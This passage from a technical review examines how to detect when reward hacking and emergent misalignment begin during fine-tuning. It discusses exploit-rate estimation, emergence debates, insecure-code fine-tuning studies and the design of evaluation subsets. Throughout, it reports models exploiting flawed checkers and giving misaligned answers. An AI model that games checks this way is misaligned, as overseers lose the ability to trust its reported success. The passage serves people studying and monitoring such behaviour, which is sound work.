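EleutherAI describes the early errors as two to five orders of magnitude. The published ratios for checkpoints 6 and 25 are about ten times smaller than the published rates imply, so the last column shows ratios calculated from the rates. The estimates also fell a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the measured rate rose, and three of them exceed 100%, which no true rate can. Both are signs that a few heavily weighted samples dominated the results.

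The formula gives the right answer on average, but its estimates were nearly always too low. For example, suppose a model hacks by accident in 3 answers out of 10,000 and deliberately in one out of a million. The proposal produces deliberate hacks half the time and accidental ones only once in a million samples. A batch of 1,000 samples then contains about 500 deliberate hacks with tiny weights, and the estimate is one in a million. About one batch in a thousand also contains an accidental hack, which has a weight of 300 and raises the estimate to 30%. The average over many batches is correct, but 99.9% of batches give an estimate that is 300 times too low.

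*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage. Under-coverage fits EleutherAI's results well, because most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning, while the donor's openings were about exploiting the checker. For the four late types, the estimate at checkpoint 25 was 0.081%, close to the measured 0.099%. Direct sampling found no exploits of these types at earlier checkpoints, so there is no measured rate to compare with the earlier estimates.

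Importance sampling has worked better on other tasks. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested it on small models with target words that appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion random inputs. They could check the estimates because they had also run each model on more than 4 billion inputs. Angell and colleagues used a version of the target model that they had pushed towards harmful answers by altering its internal activity. On harmful requests, their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Yang and colleagues trained the proposal and tested it on events as rare as one in a billion. The simplest events were appearances of particular words. When these had probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting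 the training of the proposal.

Liu and colleagues generate many answers in parallel with the original model, without a separate proposal. Their method pauses at intervals to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It then copies answers in the sparse, promising groups and drops some from the crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is correct on average however the answers are grouped, but poor grouping makes it noisier. Accidental exploits could be hard for this method because they may begin like any other answer.

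All these groups tested finished models. To find when an exploit began during training, a team would need estimates that are comparable across checkpoints, and EleutherAI's were not.

### Predicting which exploits will become common

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their values. For each exploit type, EleutherAI calculated how fast the estimate rose over the first two or three checkpoints and used this slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever exceed 10%. The rate exceeded 10% in 6 of the 16 cases. Most of the other 10 came from control models trained on other data.

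The researchers scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case from the 6 has a steeper slope than one from the 10. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Source of the reasoning openings | Data up to about checkpoint 5 | Data up to about checkpoint 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Donor copy of the same model | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Donor from another model family | 0.63 | 0.82 |
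| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

At checkpoint 15, the exploit rate was 0.45%, so a 32-attempt test would have shown no exploits 87% of the time. The method therefore detected something that a small direct evaluation would usually have missed.

EleutherAI warns that the task was probably too easy, because the slopes mainly had to distinguish a model trained on exploits from models trained on unrelated material. Only two of the 10 negative cases came from the exploit-trained model. A random ranking of its eight types would put those two at the bottom one time in 28, so the result is only suggestive. A real monitor would have to pick out the runs that will hack from others trained on the same problems, including runs that find exploits nobody has thought to look for. The study also doesn't compare importance sampling with the most obvious alternative, the slope of the directly measured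 exploit rate. That slope was zero up to checkpoint 15 for the four late types, so importance sampling may well have an unmeasured advantage there.

### Sudden jumps and coarse measurements

EleutherAI's exploit rate rose 22-fold between checkpoints 6 and 44, doubling about every eight or nine steps. This growth was steadier than it looks on an ordinary linear plot, where the rate seems to stay close to zero until checkpoint 25 and then rise sharply. Researchers had already debated the same kind of pattern in models of increasing size.

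In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In many published curves, scores stayed near chance up to a certain model size and then rose sharply. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that many of these jumps resulted from how abilities were measured. They attribute the jumps mainly to scoring rules that give no credit for partly correct answers, and partly to test sets too small to detect low success rates.

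Their argument is easiest to follow with arithmetic problems. If a model gets each digit right independently with probability s, it gets a whole five-digit answer right with probability s⁵. The table shows the results a 32-question test would give as s rises steadily.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right | Chance that 32 questions yield no correct answer |
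|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 93% |
| 50% | 3% | 36% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 59% | almost 0% |

All-or-nothing scoring can make smooth improvement look sudden, and a small test can make low scores look like zero. Schaeffer and colleagues tested both effects on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing rule but generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance, which showed that their apparent inability was an artifact of too few questions. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks.

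The same arithmetic may help explain why some exploits appeared late. EleutherAI notes that the late types were generally more complicated. If the model gets each step right 10% of the time, a three-step exploit succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, while a one-step exploit succeeds once in 10. Complicated exploits could then appear later even if the model learned every step at the same pace. Nobody has tested this on the djinn problems.

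Schaeffer and colleagues stated that their results do not rule out real emergent abilities, and others soon reported jumps that remained after the metric was changed. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, which allows partial credit. Scores on two question sets, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, still began to rise abruptly. Snell and colleagues also point out that a developer may care about an all-or-nothing outcome. Reward hacking can have such an outcome, since a hack that almost fools the checker earns no reward.

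They also found a way to study models too weak to score above chance. Fine-tuning on a task made the jump appear in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data made it appear in weaker models still. By extrapolating back to little or no fine-tuning, they could in some cases predict the jump from models trained with a quarter of the computation needed to reach it. Some models that score at chance can therefore be much closer to gaining an ability than others.

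Work since 2025 has moved away from classifying jumps as either real or false. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that had learned the skill and a group that had not. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, but a researcher who trained one model per size would see a sudden jump wherever two successive models fell into different groups. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error. They found the same pattern when they partly reset Qwen2.5 models 80 times and retrained them on a mixture that included MMLU questions.

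The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all. It favours a stricter test from *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), which calls for evidence of a new internal mechanism as well as a jump in scores. Most of the 137 abilities once listed as emergent remain untested by that standard. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats a claim of emergence as stronger if it holds up under changes in the metric, the prompt and the part of the data studied.

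Most of this debate concerns model size, but Zhao and colleagues' explanation also fits reward hacking during training. Hacking appeared in only some of Wong and colleagues' runs on easy problems, so an average over all of those runs would rise more gently than the curve of any single run where it appeared.

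## When emergent misalignment appears during fine-tuning

It is harder to tell when emergent misalignment begins than when a coding exploit does, because any fine-tuning can change how a model answers unrelated questions. Experimenters therefore compare the model with a control, and the measured onset depends on when they can tell the two apart.

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and a control copy on secure code. They tested both on 240 unfinished sentences, 30 in each of eight categories such as deception and power-seeking. One begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Each copy completed every sentence three times, and a language model scored each copy's 720 completions from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. The gap is the control's average score minus the average score of the copy trained on insecure code.

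A checkpoint counts as safe if the gap is not statistically significant (p ≥ 0.05). The reported checkpoint is the latest safe one, found by searching backwards from the end of training. Of 23 runs with 12 open models, seven ended with a significant gap.

| Model and seed | Gap at the end | Last safe step (of 40) | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 3.06 points | 8 | 93.3% |
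| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 4.42 | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 1.21 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 1.02 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 1.00 | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5% |

The last column measures how far the model had moved towards writing insecure code on held-out examples. The claim that misalignment follows task learning is based on this column's average of 93%. Misalignment appears late only relative to task learning, since the average last safe step is 21, about halfway through training.

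The paper describes a checkpoint every 5 steps, but all seven safe steps in the table are multiples of 4 and none is a multiple of 5. Other results in the paper include steps 1, 2, 3 and 31, so the experimenters may have saved extra checkpoints. Because of this discrepancy, each safe step could be off by a few steps. This hardly matters for DeepSeek-V3.1 with seed 100, because the model had learned 93.3% of the task by step 8 and 99.7% by step 12.

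### How a weaker test delays the onset

Statistical significance depends on the precision of the comparison as well as the size of the gap between models and their controls. At the end of training, the gap was 0.99 points for Llama-3.1-70B with seed 100 and 1.00 points for Qwen3-30B-Base with seed 200. The Llama comparison was less precise, so its p-value was 0.051 and the result did not count as emergent misalignment. The Qwen result did count, with a p-value below 0.001.

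The same effect can change when misalignment appears to begin. Suppose misalignment grows steadily from the first step and the gap reaches 2 points at step 40. Individual scores have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and the team saves a checkpoint every 4 steps. The table shows what the backward search would find if all completions were independent. The third column covers only runs with a significant gap at the end.

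| Completions per model | Smallest significant gap | Median last safe step | Runs with a significant gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,200 | 0.11 points | 0 | 100% |
| 720 | 0.36 | 4 | 100% |
| 72 | 1.14 | 28 | 93% |
| 24 | 1.98 | 36 | 51% |

Every row describes the same model. With 72 completions, misalignment seems to start after step 28, so a team would probably conclude that the model had learned the task first. Part of the delay comes from the backward search. The true gap reaches 1.14 points at step 23, but one unlucky result after that is enough for a later checkpoint to count as safe.

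The run with the latest onset in the real data, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, also had an imprecise test. Its final gap of 2.29 points had a p-value of 0.010, which implies a standard error of about 0.9 points. With 720 scores per copy on a 10-point scale, the standard error could not exceed 0.27 points, so at least one copy must have had fewer than 70 scores. Schreiber and Goldstein excluded completions that their grader classed as code, which may explain the missing scores. If the test was equally imprecise at step 36, a gap of up to 1.7 points would have counted as safe there, even though Qwen3-235B counts as misaligned with final gaps of 1.02 and 1.21 points.

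This shows that a non-significant result is weak evidence of safety unless the team also reports how large a gap the test could have missed. It does not show that any of the seven dates is wrong. Excluding DeepSeek-V3.1-Base lowers the average only from 93% to 92%, and the same reasoning applies to the other six runs to a lesser degree.

A team can avoid the problem by deciding in advance how large a gap it would tolerate. Suppose the limit is 0.5 points, and a checkpoint counts as safe only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap lies below that limit. In the example above, a checkpoint with no gap would pass 77% of the time with 720 completions and 14% of the time with 72. With fewer completions, the last step judged safe would then come earlier, which is the safer direction for an error.

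### Evidence that misalignment does come later

The learning curve for DeepSeek-V3.1 with seed 100 supports the paper's claim. The gap stays near zero until step 8 and then rises sharply. Steady growth to the final 3.06 points would have produced a gap of about 0.6 by step 8. If the curve is accurate, a more precise test could not detect the onset much earlier, and the model had already learned most of the task by then.

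The evaluation can also detect early misalignment. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on the same 240 sentences. The last safe checkpoint was between steps 1 and 4 for 11 models, and the twelfth had no safe checkpoint. The evaluation alone therefore doesn't explain the late onset measured for insecure code, although a test that detects a large early change may still miss a small one. On average, the medical models had completed 38.6% of their training progress at the last safe step. This figure is not directly comparable with the 93% because it is based on the fall in training loss, whereas the 93% is based on held-out coding examples.

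Results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods, were more mixed. Truthfulness declined significantly in 13 of the insecure-code runs. In 11 of them, the model had learned an average of 99% of the task by the last safe step. In the other two, it had learned only 5.9% and 0%, so stopping early enough to avoid the decline would have left the task mostly or entirely unlearned.

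Five runs declined on both evaluations, which allows a direct comparison of the dates.

| Model and seed | Last safe step, 240 sentences | Last safe step, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 8 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 12 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 36 | 3 |

The first three pairs agree closely. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that behaviours close to the training task degrade first, and concealing a security hole is arguably closer to lying than to violence. That could explain the last row, as could the imprecision of the test on the 240 sentences. Neither explains Qwen3-235B, where the order is reversed.

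They also found evidence that does not depend on knowing when misalignment began. OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not release intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so they instead trained it with 3% of the default learning rate. The model retained 97.7% of its performance on the coding task, while the gap fell from 2.38 to 0.56 points. A model can therefore learn this task with much less misalignment, although a weak test could easily miss the remaining gap.

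The strongest reason to doubt that some of the training steps were safe stopping points comes from a second test of the early-stopped models. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B received hostile instructions, such as to be evil, and each condition was scored on 240 completions. With three of these instructions, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 21% to 27% for its control and 52% to 53% for the fully trained model. Even the smallest possible difference from the control, 16 points, is nearly four standard errors. So the model had already changed by the step that counted as safe, although the change did not show in its ordinary answers.

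For DeepSeek-V3.1, the early-stopped model was closer to the control. When told to be evil, it gave 45% misaligned answers, compared with 36% for the control and 74% for the fully trained model. When the instructions mentioned secure or insecure code, the control gave more misaligned answers than the early-stopped model. The claim that misalignment follows task learning is therefore well supported for DeepSeek-V3.1 but much less certain for the other models.

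### Eight questions chosen for their interest

Betley and colleagues found 20% misaligned answers on their eight selected questions and 6% on their 48 preregistered ones. This difference, which Nadaf (2026) also cites in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, is too large to explain by random sampling of answers.

Such a selection can change the measured onset of misalignment as well as its final rate. Suppose the share of misaligned answers rises linearly over 40 steps, to 20% on the eight selected questions and 6% on the other 48. If onset is the point where the share reaches 5%, it occurs at step 10 on the selected questions and at about step 33 on the others.

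Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the comparison with their own fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, using average alignment scores out of 100.

| Question set | Trained on insecure code | Trained on secure code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 selected questions | 84.1 | 95.7 | 11.7 points |
| 48 preregistered questions | 83.4 | 89.9 | 6.5 |

The gap is again much larger on the selected questions, mostly because the control did better on those eight. The model trained on insecure code scored almost the same on both sets, so a team that followed only that model would have seen little effect of the selection on these average scores.

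Even on the same eight questions, 7.5% of answers were misaligned in this replication, compared with 20% in the original study. This 2.7-fold difference between two studies of the same model family is almost as large as the 3.3-fold difference between the two question sets. Differences in training or grading must therefore matter too, so a misalignment rate from one study is a poor guide to the threshold another should use.

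The gap also varies greatly across the eight questions. It was 32 points when the experimenters asked the model for its wish and 30 points when they asked what it would do as ruler of the world, but only 2 points when a user complained about her husband. The wish and ruler questions account for 60% of the total, and without them the average gap would fall from 12.9 to 6.9 points.

Each question had about 100 answers, so more answers would hardly change these gaps. If the eight questions were a random sample of possible questions, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap would run from about 3 to 23 points. But the experimenters chose them because they were interesting, so even that wide interval understates the uncertainty.

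A single misalignment rate can also hide which behaviour has changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar misalignment rates on the original eight questions often had very different profiles across the eight behaviours. A curve based on the original questions could therefore stay flat while another behaviour got worse. Domingues and colleagues scored only finished models, each trained with one seed, so they did not measure how often this happens during training.

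### A sudden transition inside the model

Some researchers have looked for the onset in the model's weights, which avoids having to choose test questions. Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. They used a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind, whose direction of change is easy to follow. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the adapter learned, within a narrow window of training steps, the direction that produces misalignment.

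In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and risky financial advice. For each training step, they compared the adapter's movement over the previous five steps with its movement over the next five. A sudden turn appears as a spike in this measure. They found a spike at about step 200 in the first phase of training, but it did not coincide with a change in misaligned answers. In later phases, the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

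A small evaluation cannot explain why the pattern in the weights was different, because measuring the weights requires no test questions, but it could affect the comparison with behaviour. Rao and colleagues asked the original eight questions 50 times each, which gives 400 answers per checkpoint. At a 20% misalignment rate, the sampling error is only about 2 points, too small to hide a large jump. The eight questions could still be a poor guide to misalignment in general.

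The timing of the evaluations may be a bigger problem. The experimenters saved the adapter every 5 steps and evaluated "every 25th checkpoint". If they meant every 25th saved copy, the evaluations were 125 steps apart, too coarse to match a spike at step 200. If they meant every 25 steps, the spacing was adequate. They also compare the spike, which comes from the rank-1 adapter, with misalignment scores labelled as coming from a larger adapter. The labels may be wrong, but as published, the comparison is between two different training runs.

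*An Emergent Mirage* is better known for a separate finding about training data. The experimenters trained a misaligned model on safe financial advice and then on risky advice again. The safe advice seemed to restore alignment within about 40 examples and to protect the model from becoming misaligned again. The experimenters noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the risky advice made the model misaligned again. The length mismatch had changed what the model learned, so a larger evaluation of the same models would not have removed the apparent protection.

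Nadaf criticises both parts of the study: it reports no repeated seeds, error bars or significance tests, and the length mismatch was in safe answers that the experimenters generated themselves, not in the datasets of earlier studies. He points out that safe training still restored alignment after the correction, and that only the lasting protection disappeared. This reading fits the results better than the study's abstract, which describes the rapid realignment itself as largely disappearing. Nadaf argues for a stable internal basis for emergent misalignment, so he is not a neutral critic, but the missing repetitions are a serious weakness. One failed replication without error bars leaves the transition reported by Turner and colleagues unconfirmed in this setting, but does not refute it.

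Internal changes can begin before visible misbehaviour. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* reports that Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that behaviour changed well after the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data push on the weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into simpler features, and identified one feature associated with toxic characters. This feature sometimes predicted that a training procedure would cause misalignment before their 44-prompt evaluation showed any.

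Nadaf calculated how far the first training step would shift the model's preference from an aligned answer to a misaligned one on prompts unrelated to the training data. In 69% of 75 groups of related prompts, insecure code produced a larger shift towards the misaligned answers than the same code presented as teaching material. However, the difference was only about 7% of the shift that the two datasets had in common, and the direction of the step was even closer to misalignment for ordinary chat data.

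After 375 steps, the expected difference still did not appear in 400 sampled answers per model to the original eight questions. Models trained on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and those trained on the teaching version gave 4.5% to 8.0%. So sampling did not detect the effect specific to insecure code at step 375, although the preference measure had detected it at step 1. The preference measure is more sensitive, but most people would not call a model misaligned because of a small shift in preference towards misaligned answers.

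### When five samples per question are enough

A modest evaluation can be enough to decide whether a finished model has become misaligned. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had to make many such decisions for *Alignment Forecasting*, which tested whether AI systems could predict misalignment from training data. They fine-tuned 17 models on a total of 32 datasets and tested them for 16 kinds of failure, such as sycophancy and deception. For each kind, the model answered 200 multiple-choice questions 20 times each, and every question had one misaligned option.

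A failure counts as "emerged" only if its rate is significantly higher than the original model's in a question-by-question comparison. The increase must also exceed a minimum based on how much the same model changed when fine-tuned on harmless factual questions. The minimum matters because, with 200 paired questions, a rise of just half a percentage point can be statistically significant. Without it, smaller and less important changes would count as emergence as the evaluation grew.

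Chen and colleagues then simulated different numbers of answers per question for 417 cases. They treated each measured rate as the true rate, drew new answers from it at random, and applied both tests again. They repeated this 400 times.

| Answers per question | Share of cases labelled emerged |
|---|---|
| 5 | 19.5% |
| 20 | about 22% |
| 80 | 22.9% |

Collecting sixteen times as many answers raised the share by only 3.4 percentage points, or about 14 cases. At 20 answers per question, repeating the evaluation would change 2.2% of all labels and 5.9% of the positive ones. This is good evidence that a few answers per question can support a yes-or-no label, at least when there are many questions, since even the smallest budget used 1,000 answers spread over 200 questions.

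The simulation probably makes larger budgets look less useful than they are. If a model never chose the misaligned option in 20 attempts, the simulation sets that question's rate to zero, so the option will not appear in 80 simulated attempts either, even though the true rate could be as high as 14%. The simulation also used the same 200 questions throughout, so it could not show how much the labels depend on which questions the experimenters wrote.

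Estimated onset dates are more sensitive to the number of answers than these labels are. Most finished models were far from the boundary between the two labels, but a model close to its onset is near that boundary by definition. Four positive cases with increases below one percentage point were close to the significance threshold, and their labels changed in 32% of simulations with 20 answers per question, 3.6% with 40, and none with 80. A team trying to date the onset would face similar borderline decisions at several checkpoints in a row.

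## Choosing the monitoring subset

Collecting more answers per question cannot correct for a set of questions that happens to be unrepresentative. Chen and colleagues held the choice of questions constant in their simulation. A team that can run 32 tasks per checkpoint has four main ways to choose them.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random subset: one random draw, reused at every checkpoint | Checkpoints are easy to compare | One unlucky draw distorts the whole curve |
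| Redrawn random subset: a new random draw at each checkpoint | The run covers many more tasks | The curve moves even when the model does not change |
| Frozen stratified subset: a set number of tasks from each defined group, the same in every run | Small groups always appear, and runs are easy to compare | The team must know useful groups beforehand |
| Adaptive items: tasks chosen to suit each checkpoint, based on its answers so far | A few items can give a smooth curve | The method needs results from many earlier models |

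### Sampling from groups

To build a stratified subset, the team divides the full evaluation set into groups and draws some tasks at random from each. It then weights each group's hack rate by the group's share of the full set:

estimated rate = Σ W_h × R_h

Here W_h is the share of all tasks in group h, and R_h is the measured hack rate on the tasks sampled from it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that this kind of estimate is correct on average for any grouping, as long as the sample includes at least one task from every group. Poorly chosen groups therefore make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

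With one rollout per task, and groups much larger than the samples drawn from them, the variance is

Σ W_h² × s_h² / n_h

where n_h is the number of tasks drawn from group h and s_h² is the variance of a single result within the group. If the group's hack rate is r, this variance is r(1 − r).

Suppose that 50 of the 500 tasks contain an easy loophole. At some checkpoint, the model hacks in half of its rollouts on those tasks and never on the others, so the true rate is 5%. The rate estimated from a simple random sample of 32 tasks has a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 32), or 3.9 percentage points. If the team instead draws 16 tasks with the loophole and 16 without, and weights each group by its share of the 500 tasks, only the loophole tasks contribute variance. The standard deviation falls to √(0.1² × 0.25 / 16), or 1.3 points.

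The same design does worse than a simple random sample if the model hacks in 5% of rollouts in both groups. Its standard deviation is then √((0.1² + 0.9²) × 0.0475 / 16), or 4.9 points, compared with 3.9, because half the sample comes from a tenth of the tasks and too little is left for the rest.

The table adds two other ways of dividing the 32 tasks and a later stage of training, when the model always hacks the easy group and has begun to hack the others. The last column gives the chance that the subset contains none of 25 other tasks that share an unknown loophole.

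| Easy tasks + other tasks | Half of easy group hacked, others never | 5% hacked everywhere | Easy group always hacked, half of others | Chance of missing the unknown loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 3.9 points | 3.9 | 8.8 | 18% |
| 3 + 29 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 8.4 | 18% |
| 8 + 24 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 9.2 | 24% |
| 16 + 16 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 11.3 | 39% |

The standard deviations assume a perfect grader and independent rollouts. They also leave out the correction for a finite set of tasks, which would lower the first figure only from 3.9 to 3.8.

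The 3 + 29 split is close to the groups' true shares and is at least as good as simple random sampling in every column. More generally, *Rank-Reliable Teacher-Guided Fitness Approximation for Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) proves that a sample divided in proportion to group size is never less precise than a simple random sample of the same size, apart from the finite-set correction. This is because the total variance is the sum of the variance within groups and the variance between groups, and a proportional sample removes the variance between groups.

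For a team that wants to see the easy loophole early, 8 + 24 is a reasonable compromise. The 16 + 16 split also makes an onset harder to date, because a single hack outside the easy group adds 0.9/16, or 5.6 percentage points, to the estimate, which is enough to cross a 5% threshold. Plotting a separate curve for each group avoids this problem by showing which group of tasks caused the rise.

### Dividing the sample between groups

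When the variances are known, Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate. It draws tasks from each group in proportion to W_h × s_h, the group's share of all tasks times its standard deviation. But the best allocation changes during training. In the example, the whole sample would come from the easy group while only that group is being hacked, and from the other group once the model always hacks the easy one. A subset designed for the first stage would therefore miss the start of hacking in the other group.

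The variances are also unknown beforehand. *ReLE* (2026), an evaluation system for Chinese language models, estimates them from a pilot sample of 5% of each group, then gives more items to the groups with more variable scores. In a group of 50 tasks, the pilot would include only two or three. If the model hacked in 10% of rollouts, three rollouts would still show no hacks 73% of the time, and the group would seem to need no further attention. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites work by Cai and Rafi showing that noise from a small pilot can make an estimated Neyman allocation less efficient than an equal split.

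Some methods guard against this. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sets a minimum number of items per group and a minimum value for the estimated variance. Liu and colleagues estimate the spread in each group from a smaller model's answers and add a constant of 0.75. Since the estimate cannot exceed 0.5, no group is sampled more than 1.67 times as heavily as another of the same size. With 70 items, their method reduced the squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling, which makes the typical error about 15% smaller. This reduction is useful but much smaller than the threefold improvement in the most favourable column of the table.

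As with a random subset, the error bar can be misleading. If a group of 16 tasks has no hacks, its estimated variance is zero. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which presents a reduced test set for finding illicit transactions, notes the same problem in its own groups. For such a group, the team should instead report an upper limit on the hack rate, which is about 19% by the 3/n formula described earlier.

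### Which groups to use

Exploit type is a natural grouping when a team knows the loopholes. The djinn library has 26 types, and if they were equally common, a random subset of 32 problems would miss about seven of them. A stratified subset could include every type, but one or two problems per type are too few to learn much about any of them. Merging similar types into a few larger groups is more practical.

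Dividing the sample among such groups may improve coverage much more than precision. The four late exploit types in EleutherAI's fine-tuning run account for 62 of roughly 156 test problems. Based on the measured exploit rates, sampling early and late types in proportion to their share of the test problems would reduce the variance by less than 1% at checkpoints 25 and 44, and by about 8% at checkpoint 228. The rates in the two groups were too similar for a larger reduction.

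Difficulty is easier to measure, because the original model solves many problems honestly before training. It is also relevant to hacking, since Wong and colleagues saw less hacking on easy problems. Chakma and colleagues showed that individual problems often move between difficulty classes when the evaluation is repeated. This is tolerable for a stratified subset if the team fixes the classes in advance, because a misplaced problem then only reduces precision.

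The original model's hack rate on each task would be the most direct basis for grouping, but it is usually too low to measure. At a rate of 0.1%, 32 rollouts on each of 500 tasks would produce about 16 hacks, with none on nearly all tasks. A team could instead use hack rates from an earlier run, or explicitly ask the model to look for loopholes. Prompted rates can differ greatly from unprompted ones. After EleutherAI fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on other exploits, both models found about 35% of the test exploits when asked to look for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, but Qwen exploited less than 5%. Such rates may help sort tasks into groups, but they cannot replace measuring the model's normal behaviour.

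None of these groupings covers an exploit that nobody has anticipated. The team therefore also needs a group for tasks with no known loophole, and it should draw those tasks at random instead of picking typical ones. As the table showed, every task moved from this group to a group for a known loophole increases the chance of missing a new loophole.

A few extra tasks, redrawn at each checkpoint, would reduce that risk. Suppose the model always hacks the 25 tasks with the unknown loophole. Eight extra tasks drawn at random from all 500 would include none of those 25 tasks 66% of the time at one checkpoint, but 13% of the time over five checkpoints. The team can leave these results out of the main curve so that the changing tasks don't add noise to it.

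EleutherAI also proposes testing "canaries", which are easily hackable problems placed in an evaluation to give early warning. They could form another group with its own curve. If the team added them specially, they aren't part of the full evaluation set, so they should have zero weight in the estimated rate.

### When fewer questions work better

A larger test is not always a better one for comparing models. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman and colleagues evaluated 465 models on 30 benchmarks and defined two quantities:

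signal = (highest model score − lowest model score) / average score

noise = standard deviation over a run's last checkpoints / average score

The signal comes from several models trained with similar amounts of computation, and the noise from late checkpoints of a single run. Among models with about 1.5 billion weights, the science benchmark ARC Challenge had a signal of 0.193 and a noise of 0.021, a signal-to-noise ratio of about 9. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, had a similar signal but a ratio of about 40, because its scores varied much less between checkpoints. The 1.7-point range over 30 checkpoints mentioned earlier is an example of the noise on ARC Challenge.

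The ratio helped predict whether small experiments give the right answer. Heineman and colleagues took small and large models that an earlier project had trained on 25 datasets, and counted how often the small models ranked a pair of datasets in the same order as the large ones. Across benchmarks, the ratio explained about 63% of the variation in this agreement.

Heineman and colleagues then ranked the parts of a benchmark by their ratios and kept the best. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, a subset of 16 subjects had a higher ratio than the full set and raised the agreement by 2.6 points. On a machine-written benchmark, a subset of 6 subtasks raised it by 5 points. They appear to have selected and tested these subsets on the same collection of models, so some of the gain may be luck. They also report that 10 of the 20 MMLU subjects with the most labelling errors were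 among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About seven would be expected by chance, so this is only weak evidence that the ratio identifies bad questions.

Adding questions reduced noise on most benchmarks up to about 1,000 items, after which some improved little. A random set of 300 questions from one science test was less noisy than a machine-written benchmark with more than 30,000 questions. The noise in this comparison includes real changes in the model between checkpoints, which more questions cannot remove.

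Averaging the final checkpoints reduces that noise. When Heineman and colleagues averaged scores for both the small and the large models, agreement on the 30-benchmark average rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. This works because late checkpoints differ little, but averaging around an onset makes it harder to tell when the onset occurred.

Their noise measure also works poorly for hack rates, because it divides by the average score. With 32 single rollouts, a constant hack rate of 1% would have a noise of about 1.8, compared with 0.18 for a rate of 50%. A team that kept only the low-noise groups would discard the ones where hacking is still rare.

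Another improvement was to replace right-or-wrong scoring with the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. This raised the signal-to-noise ratio on a programming benchmark from 2.0 to 41.8. EleutherAI tried a similar method for exploits, using the probability that the model gave to examples to predict which exploits would become common, but the predictions were no better than guessing (AUC of 0.50 and 0.45). Unlike a maths question, which has one correct answer, a flawed checker can be exploited in many ways, so the examples may not resemble the exploit that the model will find.

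### Choosing items for each checkpoint

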